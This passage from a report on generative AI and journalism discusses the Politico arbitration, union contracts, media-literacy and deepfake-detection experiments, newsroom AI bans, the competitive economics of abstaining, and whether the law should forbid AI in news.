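On 26 November 2025, the arbitrator found that Politico had violated the contract in its use of both tools. Politico had not given the required notice or the chance to negotiate, and neither tool had adequate human oversight. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found "glaring errors" in the reports and wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output" on accuracy and accountability. Most public accounts of the findings, including the one in Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025), come from the union, so they may emphasise what helped its side.

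After the ruling, the two sides negotiated over a remedy for months before Politico agreed to close Report Builder and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

The contract let journalists challenge their own management before someone independent, which an ethics code alone could not have done. But the agreement came about 21 months after the first grievance. Readers had seen the faulty convention summaries long before then, and Report Builder stayed in use for months after the union first objected to it. Independent evaluation before launch, the Paris Charter idea that publishers rejected, could probably have found the Roe v. Wade error in an afternoon.

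#### Who has a contract

Few journalists can use this route. Only about one in six at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, though another 41 percent said they would join one if they could, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*. The article also reports that the federal agency that protects union rights was already short of money and staff before President Trump's changes to it.

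Journalists have kept adding AI clauses to contracts. Employees of The Philadelphia Inquirer approved a three-year contract with AI safeguards (Editor and Publisher, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*). In December 2025, American journalists started News Not Slop, a national campaign for such safeguards. These efforts depend on existing unions, and small local newspapers, where the audit found more AI-written text, may not have a union.

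### The case for voluntary codes

Press freedom is the best argument for leaving the rules to journalists. An official who can judge an editor's review could use that power against a critical newspaper, a risk that a voluntary code avoids. Publishers made a related argument when they rejected outside evaluation, but they were protecting their own freedom to choose tools as much as journalists' freedom to report.

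Codes are also faster to change than laws. In 2023, AP expected to update its AI guidance as often as every three months, according to PopSci. The EU's labelling duties were still a draft then and did not apply until August 2026. But the Society of Professional Journalists had not revised its code for 12 years before the 2026 draft, and one revision takes about a year of meetings and feedback.

A newsroom can loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them. AP at first kept AI-written text out of its published news. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes a later change that let AI suggest headlines for an editor to review, and AP's 2026 rules permit more uses. Loosening the rules may be sensible, because the software has improved and a journalist still checks the result, but it makes the effect of a code hard to measure. If an employer has just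 rewritten a rule to fit what its journalists want to do, their compliance doesn't show that the rule changed anything.

Journalists can also fit a code to their work better than a legislator could. AP's rules distinguish transcribing an interview from verifying a source. The Council of Europe asks for particular care with outputs that could harm an individual or affect society, such as election results. A law listing every such case would be long and soon out of date.

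The main criticism of voluntary codes is that they bind only conscientious newsrooms. Russell and colleagues found a newspaper called the Argonaut that seemed to consist entirely of AI-written articles under the names of invented reporters, whom no professional association could discipline. Meanwhile, an honest competitor pays editors to check its copy and may lose readers' trust when it discloses that it used AI.

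Laws are also hard to enforce against an anonymous site, so this is only partly an objection to voluntary rules. The objection is stronger for established publishers that could follow a code but find it cheaper not to. Yet a code can matter for these publishers even if they never intended it to be enforceable. Politico's management could have rewritten its own ethical standards and style guide, but once the union's contract referred to those standards, the arbitrator could use them to judge what the company had published.

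## Does public education help people judge the news?

Ethics codes apply only to newsrooms that adopt them. Public education, another of the four most common answers in the 2023 European survey, targets readers, so it could help even when nobody has checked or labelled what they see. Whether it does depends on whether lessons improve people's judgement or only make them more suspicious. Most experiments have tested lessons that take minutes, not years of schooling.

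### Four kinds of education

People who call for education can mean quite different things:

- General media literacy applies to news of every kind, whatever tools produced it.
- Lessons about AI explain how the technology works and what harm it can do.
- Practice in spotting fakes trains people to recognise AI-made pictures, video or text.
- Training for journalists is for people who produce the news.

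The Europeans mostly wanted the first kind. Kieslich and colleagues quote one developer's story in which a character knows that most readers are not educated enough to question a picture on a news site.

The American proposals covered all four kinds. Barnett and colleagues report average agreement of 6.77 out of 7 for schools teaching digital literacy and critical engagement, 6.74 for teaching about the harms of AI and 6.59 for teaching students to identify fake news. Educating journalists about the risks of AI scored 6.07, and technology companies offering classes in using AI effectively scored 5.06.

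Raters did not explain why they gave education in schools such high priority. It may have appealed to them because lessons, unlike bans, don't restrict anyone, and because schools already have pupils, teachers and a timetable. Age may also have mattered, since half the raters were 42 or older and most would not have to attend the classes. Raters gave education by local communities a much lower priority, although many agreed with it.

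Education is also a common suggestion for misinformation in general. In *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025), researchers interviewed people from various disciplines and sorted their proposals into four categories: educating people, labelling misinformation, providing evidence and deleting misinformation. Most of the misinformation experts they then surveyed supported eight of the 11 proposals, which is encouraging but does not show whether lessons work.

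### How to tell whether a lesson worked

Researchers often measure success by discernment, the gap in belief between true and false items. Suppose a course lowers belief in false items from 40 to 25 percent, and in true items from 80 to 70 percent:

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| False items believed | 40% | 25% |
| True items believed | 80% | 70% |
| Discernment | 40 points | 45 points |
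| Wrong judgements about 50 true and 50 false items | 30 | 27.5 |
| Wrong judgements about 95 true and 5 false items | 21 | about 30 |

After the course, discernment is five points higher, but people trust true news less. Whether they make fewer mistakes depends on how much of what they read is false. Among 100 items, wrong judgements fall slightly if 50 are false. If only five are false, wrong judgements rise by almost half, because people doubt nine or ten more true items and reject less than one more false one. With these figures, the course reduces mistakes only if more than 40 percent of the items are false.

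Experiments often show people at least as many false items as true ones, but Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, cite evidence that misinformation makes up only a small part of what people see online. Some mistakes also do more harm than others, and believing in one fake medical cure may do more damage than doubting ten accurate reports about a town council.

Tulin and colleagues prefer two measures from signal detection theory, which studies how people tell a signal from noise. Discrimination measures how well people separate true items from false ones, and bias measures whether they lean towards answering "true" or "false". Researchers calculate discrimination from the share of true items that people call true and the share of false items that they call true. They convert each share into a position on a bell curve, then subtract the second position from the first.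 In the example, discrimination rises only from about 1.1 to 1.2. Bias changes more, from a lean towards "true" to a slight lean towards "false".

Teaching people to be more suspicious of news may not help, because they may already be too doubtful. Tulin and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of many experiments by Pfänder and Altay, which found that people are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A good course would therefore also teach people when to believe a news story.

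### Tips help more than explanations of AI

Lessons with specific tips have done better than lessons about the technology. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, recruited 1,200 Americans and randomly gave them one of five short lessons or none. Each person then judged ten AI-made and five real images, and about 70 percent of those in the analysis judged a new set two weeks later.

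The first lesson gave written tips on common errors in AI-generated images, such as merged fingers, overly glossy skin and impossible shadows. A second added an example picture to each tip, and a third turned the same material into a timed game. A fourth let people practise on ten images and told them whether each answer was right, but gave no tips. The last explained in a paragraph how an image generator learns from millions of pictures.

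| Lesson | AI images recognised | Real images recognised | AI images recognised two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 64% |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 68% |
| Tips with pictures | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 62% |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 84% | 64% |
| Explanation of AI | 64% | 84% | 64% |

Only the two sets of tips significantly improved people's ability to recognise AI images. Two weeks later, none of the differences was statistically significant. The groups that had read tips were still four or five points ahead, so a small lasting benefit is possible but unproven.

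Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their results are inconclusive. People who saw the illustrated tips recognised four percentage points fewer real images than the group without a lesson, and the statistical test was consistent with both a harmful drop and no drop. Even if the drop is real, those people got better overall at telling real images from AI images, because their gain on AI images was three times as large.

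Explaining what AI can do may make matters worse. Tulin and colleagues showed 897 Canadian adults short videos about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create either political disinformation or art. The videos gave no advice on how to spot fakes. Viewers became more likely to call news items false, but no better at telling true items from false ones.

This raises a concern about one of the most popular American proposals, teaching children about the harms of AI in school. Such lessons could produce the same general suspicion unless they also teach children how to check what they see. However, schools have far more time than a short video allows, so they can teach both the harms and how to check.

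Advice about the news can also make people doubt true claims. In 2022, researchers showed mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news about misinformation to about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States, tips on spotting misinformation lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points on a four-point scale. Tips on spotting biased news did not, and they made people in the United States and Poland doubt true claims more. Neither set of tips significantly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones in these two countries, and in Hong Kong neither significantly affected belief in true or false claims. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the side effects had disappeared.

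Those participants had read only two posts, and people might remember a full course for longer. But fading is a common problem, and *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites work by Maertens and colleagues on how such lessons lose their effect as people forget them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot made people believe false claims less but did not make them better at judging new claims on their own.

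### Warning people about manipulation

Prebunking, also called inoculation, teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques before they encounter them. A typical lesson explains that misinformation often appeals to fear or borrows an expert's authority, then shows a harmless example. Because prebunking does not require fact-checking a particular claim, it is an attractive defence against AI-written falsehoods that can spread before anyone has investigated them.

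The results so far are mixed. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of prebunking games which found that players had become more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. In other experiments, a lesson about emotional language improved people's ability to tell the two apart only when researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

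Guo and colleagues tried to design a better lesson. They used AI to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65 percent of the claims. In the full version of the lesson, people learned about 13 groups of strategies and practised on three claims. They also read that persuasive language does not by itself make a claim false. Honest health warnings also appeal to fear, so a reader who treats such appeals as proof of deception would reject them.

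The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to this lesson, part of it, a reminder to consider accuracy, or no lesson. Everyone then rated seven true claims and 13 false ones written by AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Across all claims, the full lesson increased discernment by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on topics people said were unfamiliar, and close to zero for familiar topics.

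Belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, at about 5.1. This is the most promising result, because it suggests that a lesson on manipulation need not make people cynical. The benefit is less certain, as few people visibly applied what they had learned. Among those who had the lesson, only 4.1 percent of the explanations for ratings of false claims named one of the strategies, compared with 1.3 percent among those who had no lesson. Guo and colleagues measured judgement straight after the lesson, so they cannot say how long any gain lasts.

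### Leaving the page to check a source

Fact-checkers often judge an unfamiliar website by opening a new tab to find out who runs the site and look for other reports of the same event, a method called lateral reading. A reader who sees an anonymous post about a hospital closure could look for the hospital's own announcement instead of studying the post for signs of AI.

The main advantage of lateral reading is that it doesn't depend on flaws in AI-made content. If a forged video of a minister is visually perfect, a search may still show that no reliable news organisation has reported the speech. A search would also expose an old photograph presented as new, which lessons about AI artefacts could not help readers detect.

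Geissler and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have used lateral reading to improve people's judgement of false text, but call it time-consuming, demanding and impractical for everyday use. Reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture, has the same drawbacks. For example, someone who spent two minutes checking each of 50 posts a day would need 100 minutes, but would need only four to check the two posts they wanted to share. Schools could therefore reasonably teach people when to check as well as how.

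Since teachers began to recommend lateral reading, search engines have also started showing AI summaries above many results. These summaries did worse than chatbots in NPR's test with foreign propaganda. A pupil who leaves a dubious page and reads only the summary may replace one unreliable source with another, so lessons now have to include opening the sources behind the summary.

### Can people keep up with better fakes?

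Tips to look for merged fingers become useless once image generators draw hands correctly. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes how clues that expose images from older generators may not work for newer ones. People may also learn new clues as they see more AI-made images, so their ability to spot them does not necessarily fall each time the technology improves.

Recent AI videos are hard to recognise without training. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent AI generators to make 2,420 videos of people speaking in public, and compared them with 271 real ones. The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound. People recognised 52.6 percent of the AI videos, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 percent in two other recent collections.

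Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6 percent as close to chance. But viewers could see some difference, since they called 76 percent of the real videos real and only 47 percent of the AI ones. That ability is far too weak to rely on when deciding whether a politician really made a speech.

Training can help with still images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment with US government analysts. After an expert spent 30 minutes showing them patterns in 50 AI-made and seven real images, the analysts were better at telling the two apart. Few schools could offer such an expert, and intelligence analysts have a professional reason to pay attention that most pupils lack.

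More specialised lessons may work better but be harder to use. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) tested people on fake faces from five generators. Training improved accuracy, and lessons about one generator worked better than general ones. But someone who finds a suspicious portrait online rarely knows which generator made it. Faces from newer generators were not always harder to recognise as fake, so new generators do not immediately make every lesson obsolete.

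Practice in spotting fakes therefore seems most useful for people who do it regularly and can update their knowledge, such as picture editors and fact-checkers. Everyone else is better off checking the source, even though it takes longer.

### What happened when a newspaper tested its readers

Most of these experiments measure survey answers, but a field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung also followed what people did afterwards. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports on this experiment, in which 17,199 readers took a short quiz in February and March 2025. About half had to say which pictures in three pairs were AI-made, while the others had to say where news photographs were taken.

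Readers got 28 percent of the answers right on the AI quiz, barely more than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The quiz didn't teach them how to improve, so it tested the effect of learning how difficult the task is.

Readers who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation, by about 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in news organisations and social media platforms fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, and they also trusted the Süddeutsche Zeitung slightly less. An earlier version of the research, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), estimated the fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations.

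Yet these readers used the newspaper more. The researchers could track about 6,000 people, and those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website about 2.5 percent more often over the next three days. After five months, their subscription rate was about 1.1 percentage points higher than the other group's, and they had roughly a third fewer cancellations. The researchers estimate that this would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

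Campante and colleagues explain this by comparing the newspaper with its alternatives. If AI makes all news harder to trust, readers may trust a careful newspaper somewhat less but need it more, because other sources have become worse. Lower reported trust in news therefore does not always mean people turn away from good journalism.

The result may not apply to the wider public. About 94 percent of participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and nearly half were 60 or older. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not change their habits. The effect on attitudes may also be brief, because a survey of 1,683 other people in February 2026 found no significant difference in concern or trust. One of the four researchers works for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, which has a commercial interest in such quizzes.

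The same team ran a larger trial in autumn 2025, with about 150,000 subscribers. Some received an article and quiz that taught them how to identify deepfake videos (Campante and colleagues, 2025, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*). The main outcomes were visits and subscriptions, so this trial too was designed to measure how education affects a newspaper more than what readers learn.

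### What governments provide

Some countries teach media literacy in school. Finland, for example, teaches "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and produce many kinds of text and media, across school subjects. National AI strategies often promise education too, but not necessarily the kind that would help people judge the news. Barnett and colleagues cite the researcher Daniel Schiff, who distinguishes "Education for AI" from "AI for Education" and argues that citizens need to understand the ethical and social side of AI as well as learn technical skills.

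The EU's AI Act deals with a narrower group. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that the people operating those systems for them knew enough about AI. A newspaper that used a chatbot had this duty for its reporters and editors, but not for its readers. The article came closer to the training that journalists have asked for than to the public education that Europeans proposed in 2023.

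Better evidence on schools may come from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD plans to assess media and AI literacy in the survey's 2029 round. The results could show how well pupils in different countries judge information, although something other than lessons may explain a country's good scores. If the test mainly rewarded pupils for rejecting false items, a country could also improve its score by teaching them to distrust everything.

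### Does education let producers off the hook?

A common objection is that education makes readers responsible for a problem that publishers, technology companies and forgers created. Some participants in the European survey held readers partly responsible. But checking an article takes much less time at the source. If 100,000 people each spent two minutes checking it, that would take more than 3,300 hours in total, while an editor might do the same check in one hour before publication.

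Education also reaches people unevenly. The review *Countering Misinformation* describes "boosts", optional measures that strengthen people's own skills. Boosts are fairly safe for democracy because nobody decides for readers what they may see, but people who are busy, uninterested or already convinced can skip them. Schools solve this problem only for the young, although some of the European stories described older people as especially easy to mislead.

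Defenders of public education reply that no other measure deals with content from people the law doesn't reach. The EU's labelling duty and newsroom codes do little about an anonymous site abroad or a private person's deepfake. Someone who receives a forged recording in a private message may have only their own judgement to rely on.

This reply is slightly overstated, because platforms can remove some of this material and fact-checkers can expose it. It is right about the first hours after a fake appears, before either has acted. But readers also have the least evidence then, and many cannot recognise a good AI video by looking at it. For those hours, the most useful lesson schools could teach may be to wait before believing or sharing a video.

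Teaching readers critical thinking does not excuse a publisher that prints unchecked AI copy. Such teaching cannot replace the publisher's own check because, unlike its readers, the publisher knows how it produced the article.

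## Should journalism do without generative AI?

The last of the four common answers in the 2023 European survey is to abstain from generative AI. A newsroom can give up AI entirely, or only AI-written articles, or only AI coverage of elections, and each choice prevents different mistakes. Giving it up entirely seems the simplest remedy, because the publisher then has no AI copy to check.

### What newsrooms have given up

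The Philly Plain Dealer (2026), a local news outlet in Philadelphia, pledged in January never to use AI to write for its website or print edition. It said it would "rather shut down than publish a single word written by a robot". The outlet thinks newsrooms should refuse to make AI part of their work at all, though it sees some sense in The Philadelphia Inquirer's use of an AI tool called Dewey for archival research.

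Other bans cover less than their names suggest. In October 2026, Current Affairs' *Why We're Banning AI* committed the American magazine to "remaining handmade". According to Werdmuller (2026), in *Current Affairs says it's banning AI*, its journalists may still use AI in their work, as long as they don't write or illustrate their pieces with it. The restrictions are in the magazine's union contract, so managers can't drop them on their own.

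Several local outlets have made similar promises. Resmer (2026), in *Introducing Seven Days’ Public AI Policy*, committed the Vermont weekly Seven Days to journalism, photographs and artwork made by humans. Lillis (2026), in *A human being wrote this*, made a narrower promise for Abridged, a local news site of the Californian public broadcaster PBS KVIE. The Abridged team does not use generative AI to write articles, newsletters or social media posts. CJSR, a community radio station in Edmonton, Canada, extends its ban to advertisements and to music made entirely by AI.

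GroundUp, a South African news organisation, has one of the more detailed policies. According to its *Our AI Policy*, last updated in October 2026, humans write and edit all its articles. But these articles can include some AI help with the wording, because the policy also has rules for reporters who let AI draft or rewrite sentences. These reporters must tell the editors, and GroundUp asks for their notes or earlier draft so that editors can compare the versions.

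The Associated Press lets its journalists use AI for many supporting tasks but still prohibits generative AI in news photography, according to *AP updates newsroom standards for artificial intelligence*.

| Organisation | Forbids | Allows |
|---|---|---|
| Current Affairs | Writing or illustrating articles with AI | Other uses in journalists' work |
| CJSR | AI-written or AI-voiced broadcasts; AI photographs | Help with tasks such as transcription, if the station discloses it |
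| GroundUp | Generative changes to news photographs; realistic AI pictures of real events; cloned voices | Research, fact-checking, grammar, transcription, programming |
| Associated Press | Creating, altering or enhancing news photographs with generative AI | Early research, transcription, translation, suggested headlines and summaries |

These organisations restrict AI mainly by task. Some participants in the 2023 survey wanted to restrict it by subject and keep it out of coverage of politics or war. An editor can recognise a task more easily than a subject, since a report about a flood becomes political when a minister resigns over it. But a rule based on tasks treats a football result and a casualty figure alike, although a mistake in the casualty figure could do far more harm.

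Some editors also reject opinion pieces written with AI. The financier Stanley Druckenmiller acknowledged using AI for an op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, telling a reporter "I write everything using AI now". After the newspaper defended the piece, the journalism site Nieman Lab contacted 24 American newspapers. None of the editors who replied would accept AI-written op-eds, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Editors with looser rules had less reason to reply, so the 24 newspapers may not all agree.

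A legal ban would take the decision away from editors. Some Europeans proposed one in 2023, but the EU's AI Act allows newsrooms to use generative AI.

Readers can avoid generative AI too. Kate Shuman, who writes for the Philly Plain Dealer, adds "-ai" to her Google searches to avoid AI answers. She has to remember to do this each time, and it doesn't identify which articles in the results came from a chatbot.

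### The argument from hidden errors

The main practical argument for abstention goes like this:

1. Generative AI makes errors that are hard to see.
2. Checking its work reliably costs as much as using it saves.
3. Credibility, once lost, is slow to return.
4. Newsrooms should therefore not use it.

#### Are the errors hard to see?

Many errors got past editors, at least in 2025. In the audit of American newspapers, about four in ten of the AI-generated articles checked contained them. GroundUp still warns that AI sometimes adds facts or changes direct quotations when reporters use it to clean up their copy. A changed quotation is especially hard to notice because it may read better than the original.

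Current models make fewer mistakes than earlier ones. GroundUp describes the improvement over the past few years as dramatic, and in the 2026 tests by NPR and Full Fact, chatbots mostly rejected false stories. But as errors become rarer, editors may get worse at catching them, because someone who finds a mistake in every fiftieth draft rather than every third may stop looking.

AI can also find errors that people miss. GroundUp's editors have developed a tool, based on a language model, that checks articles for inconsistencies, factual mistakes and gaps in the story. They call it very helpful, but without error counts no one can tell how much it has improved accuracy. This use is less risky than letting AI write, because if the tool misses a mistake, the article is no worse than before, provided the editors still check as carefully themselves. A newsroom that refused such a tool on principle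 might publish more errors.

#### Does checking cancel out the savings?

The answer varies so much between tasks that a general rule is hard to defend. The times in this example are invented, but they show what matters:

| Task | Without AI | With AI, including checks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a one-hour interview | 240 minutes | 17 minutes | 223 minutes |
| Writing an article from the reporter's own notes | 60 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
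| Writing an article from long, unfamiliar documents | 120 minutes | 115 minutes | 5 minutes |

The software transcribes the interview in five minutes. The reporter then picks six quotations and spends two minutes checking each against the recording. Most errors in the rest of the transcript never reach a reader, and the reporter remembers roughly what the person said. A missing "not" could still mislead a reporter who paraphrases from the transcript, so paraphrases of important statements need the same check.

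The unfamiliar documents are different because the reporter has to read them anyway. GroundUp recommends that reporters read most or all of a long document even when they have an AI summary, which can omit something important. In the example, 60 minutes of reading and 50 minutes of comparing the draft with its sources take up nearly all the time the software saved. A hurried reporter could save far more time by skipping the reading, but errors get published that way.

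GroundUp calls several AI transcription tools very good and accurate, but considers it unethical to use AI transcription when a person wants to stay anonymous or speak off the record, because the AI company may gain access to the recording. Software that runs entirely on the reporter's own computer would avoid this problem, and GroundUp's rules on confidential material allow it.

#### Is lost credibility slow to return?

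Some journalists fear that generative AI will damage their credibility. McClatchy, which owns The Sacramento Bee, uses an AI tool to produce stories under reporters' names. When managers at the paper called the tool an experiment, the investigative reporter Ariane Lange answered that "the imperilled guinea pig is our credibility", the Reuters Institute reports.

In the American experiment by Toff and Simon, an AI label lowered trust by only a few percentage points, less than that fear suggests. But the experiment did not involve a scandal, and readers who learn that a newspaper invented a quotation may react much more strongly than those who see a label. It would take years of data on real cases to know how long the damage lasts.

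Even if credibility is as fragile as Lange fears, the argument does not justify avoiding AI entirely. It gives newsrooms a good reason not to use AI for work that is hard to check, such as articles about documents nobody on staff has read, but little reason to stop using it to transcribe interviews.

### Objections that better models would not answer

Many opponents would reject AI even if it never made a mistake. The Philly Plain Dealer's reasons include job security, environmental damage and the power of technology companies.

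Jason N. Peters, one of the outlet's journalists, has received only one full-time job offer in journalism, which required 15 articles a week for $35,000 a year. Peters expects conditions in small newsrooms to get much worse if large ones make AI normal. An employer that already wants three articles a working day could use AI to demand six.

Something similar has happened in magazine fiction, where Bauer's Take a Break Fiction Feast, a British collection of short stories, paused commissions from writers. Its July 2026 issue then combined commissioned stories with in-house stories made with AI tools, according to Press Gazette, a British news site about the media industry. The magazine told writers that the tools would give its editors more time for quality and creativity. Fiction doesn't need reporting, so publishers can replace its authors more easily than they can replace a reporter who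 attends a trial.

The objection about jobs would also rule out uses of AI that some of its supporters accept. People used to earn money by typing out interviews, yet the union representatives who spoke to the Reuters Institute broadly accepted AI transcription. They seem to be defending the work that makes someone a journalist rather than every paid task in a newsroom.

GroundUp shares many of the ethical concerns, including the energy and water that data centres use, the low pay of some workers who label data, and the training of models on journalism without permission, sometimes including GroundUp's own. But it weighs them against accuracy, efficiency and affordability instead of treating them as decisive. If one small newsroom avoided generative AI, that would hardly change how much electricity AI companies use. People who object to complicity would reply that having a tiny share in something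 harmful doesn't justify taking part.

Current Affairs has a different reason, which is honesty towards readers. Werdmuller quotes the magazine as not wanting to give readers things that look like "people's genuine thoughts" but came from a mathematical formula. This reason is most convincing for opinion writing. Readers of an op-ed by a famous investor want to know what that investor thinks, and a chatbot's fluent argument may include points the investor never considered. The concern matters much less for a list of road closures, which doesn't express anyone's thoughts.

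### Why abstaining alone is expensive

A newsroom may agree with all of these objections and still use AI because its competitors do. Suppose two local news sites, A and B, compete for the same readers and advertisers. Their weekly profits, in thousands of euros, are invented:

| | B does without AI | B uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A does without AI** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 12 |
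| **A uses AI** | A earns 12, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B abstains from AI, A earns 12 by using it and 10 by abstaining. If B uses AI, A earns 6 by using it and 3 by abstaining. So A gains by using AI whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both use AI and earn 6, although each would earn 10 if both abstained.

In this example, AI lets a site publish more articles at lower cost and take readers from a slower rival. When both sites use AI, neither gains readers from the other, the extra pages lower advertising prices, and readers trust both sites less.

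Publishers have made different choices. Inquisitr's *AI disclosure* says that AI tools may help with research, drafting and editing, and that its staff check the output against reliable sources. Many of its AI-assisted stories carry the name of a desk, such as "Inquisitr Politics Desk", instead of a reporter's name. At Current Affairs, Werdmuller expects the restrictions to make it impossible to publish in high volume or at speed, and thinks this will push the magazine towards quality. Giving up volume and speed is easier for a magazine with subscribers than for a site that earns money from each page view.

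The expectation that everyone else will use AI adds to the pressure to adopt it. Barnett and colleagues cite a survey in which 87 percent of media leaders thought generative AI would somewhat or completely transform newsrooms.

The dilemma disappears if AI makes journalism better as well as cheaper. If both sites could use it to cover council meetings that no reporter attends, they might each earn 11, more than they would without AI, so abstaining would cost them money. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents is about which situation publishers are in, and the answer may differ between a weekly magazine and a local news site.

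#### What would change the result

If readers pay extra for news they know is human-made, a site that doesn't use AI earns a bonus. If that bonus is more than 3, a site does better without AI whatever the other site does. The same would be true if using AI cost every site that used it more than 3, for example through corrections, lawsuits and lost subscribers.

A bonus of 2.5 makes each site's best choice depend on what the other does. If B abstains, A earns 12.5 by abstaining and 12 by using AI. If B uses AI, A earns 5.5 by abstaining and 6 by using it. A joint pledge could work here, because neither site would gain by breaking it while the other kept it. Without a bonus, each site would gain by doing so.

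This is why campaigns ask newsrooms to act together. The Philly Plain Dealer wants others to join its pledge and calls keeping AI out of newsrooms the best long-term way to protect journalists' jobs. But a real news market has far more than two competitors, and an anonymous site that depends on AI articles has no reason to sign.

One national American campaign has a less absolute goal. *Fighting Back Against AI “Slop”* (2025), by the broadcasting union NABET-CWA, invites people to sign the News, Not Slop petition, which calls for keeping AI slop (low-quality machine-made material) out of the news. But the union also hopes for technology that "enhances human potential" and wants workers to have a strong voice in how employers use it. People can support that campaign and still use AI to transcribe an interview.

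Union contracts like the one at Politico offer something a pledge lacks, a way to hold an employer to its promise.

### Do readers want human-made news enough to pay for it?

People clearly prefer human-made news when researchers ask them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* asked people in six countries how comfortable they were with news made in different ways:

| How the news is made | Comfortable |
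|---|---|
| Entirely by a human journalist | 62% |
| Mostly by a human journalist, with some help from AI | 43% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% |
| Entirely by AI | 12% |

Even a little AI help lowered respondents' comfort considerably, which supports newsrooms that promise to use none. But their comfort also depended on the task. More than half were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar or translating an article, compared with about a fifth for an artificial presenter or author. CJSR and GroundUp make a similar distinction between helping journalists and replacing them.

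Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the largest union of American journalists, sees a business opportunity in this preference. Tameez (2026), in *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*, quotes him advising publishers not to "lean into the very unpopular thing" and to focus on people who tell stories and hold power to account. He says this formula has worked for thousands of years. But newspapers were losing advertising to the internet long before ChatGPT, so avoiding AI will not by itself pay for reporters.

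Readers who say they feel uncomfortable may also be unwilling to pay for an alternative. In experiments with real articles and headlines, AI labels changed readers' judgements only slightly. The best evidence on spending comes from the Süddeutsche Zeitung, whose readers were more likely to keep their subscriptions after learning how hard it is to recognise AI pictures. This suggests that worry about AI can increase demand for a trusted newspaper. But the newspaper did not offer those readers a "human-made" label or charge more for one, so the experiment can't show how large the bonus in the example would be.

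#### Certificates for human-made news

Press Gazette is trying to build a market for such a label. In September 2026 it launched Made by Humans, a tool that checks articles and images for signs of AI before publication. It is meant to protect publishers from running misleading AI-generated content (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*).

By November, Press Gazette believed it was the first news outlet to be independently verified as "human made". However, the certificate comes from Press Gazette's own joint venture with the company Flip-Pay, according to *Press Gazette says it may be first verified 'human-made' news outlet* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The claim of independence would be more convincing if the certificate came from an outside body that earned no income from certification.

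The detector behind a certificate can also miss AI text. In Epoch AI's test, the best detector missed 10 percent of AI passages that imitated a particular author. If a freelancer submitted ten such articles and the detector had a 90 percent chance of catching each one, at least one would get through about 65 percent of the time. Detectors can't show whether a reporter used a chatbot to find sources or summarise a court judgment. Notes, recordings and earlier drafts would be better evidence, but somebody would have to inspect them, which would make the certificate more expensive.

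Readers may pay extra for news labelled as human-made while most other sites use AI, but the label could lose some of its value once every newspaper has the same certificate. The market might then split between publishers that sell human-made news to people who can afford it and publishers that offer AI-written news for free. That would help publishers that avoid AI, but not readers who can't pay.

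### Should the law forbid it?

A legal ban would solve the competitive problem for every publisher that authorities can reach, since no site could gain by being the only one to use AI. Kieslich and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a total ban on generative AI tools is not viable, because it may conflict with freedom of expression or economic freedoms.

A ban on generative AI would affect freedom of expression because people use these tools to express themselves. A reporter who writes in a second language, for example, may use a chatbot to phrase an argument that is entirely their own. A ban would also affect economic freedom because it would stop companies from offering a product with many harmless uses.

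The objection is strong against a ban on all generative AI, but it doesn't necessarily rule out every narrower ban. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects both freedoms but permits necessary and proportionate limits on them. A ban only in journalism would not affect most people and companies. But it would single out the press, and the state would have to decide who counts as a journalist, which many journalists already consider inappropriate. It would also outlaw uses that make the news more accurate, such as GroundUp's reviewing tool.

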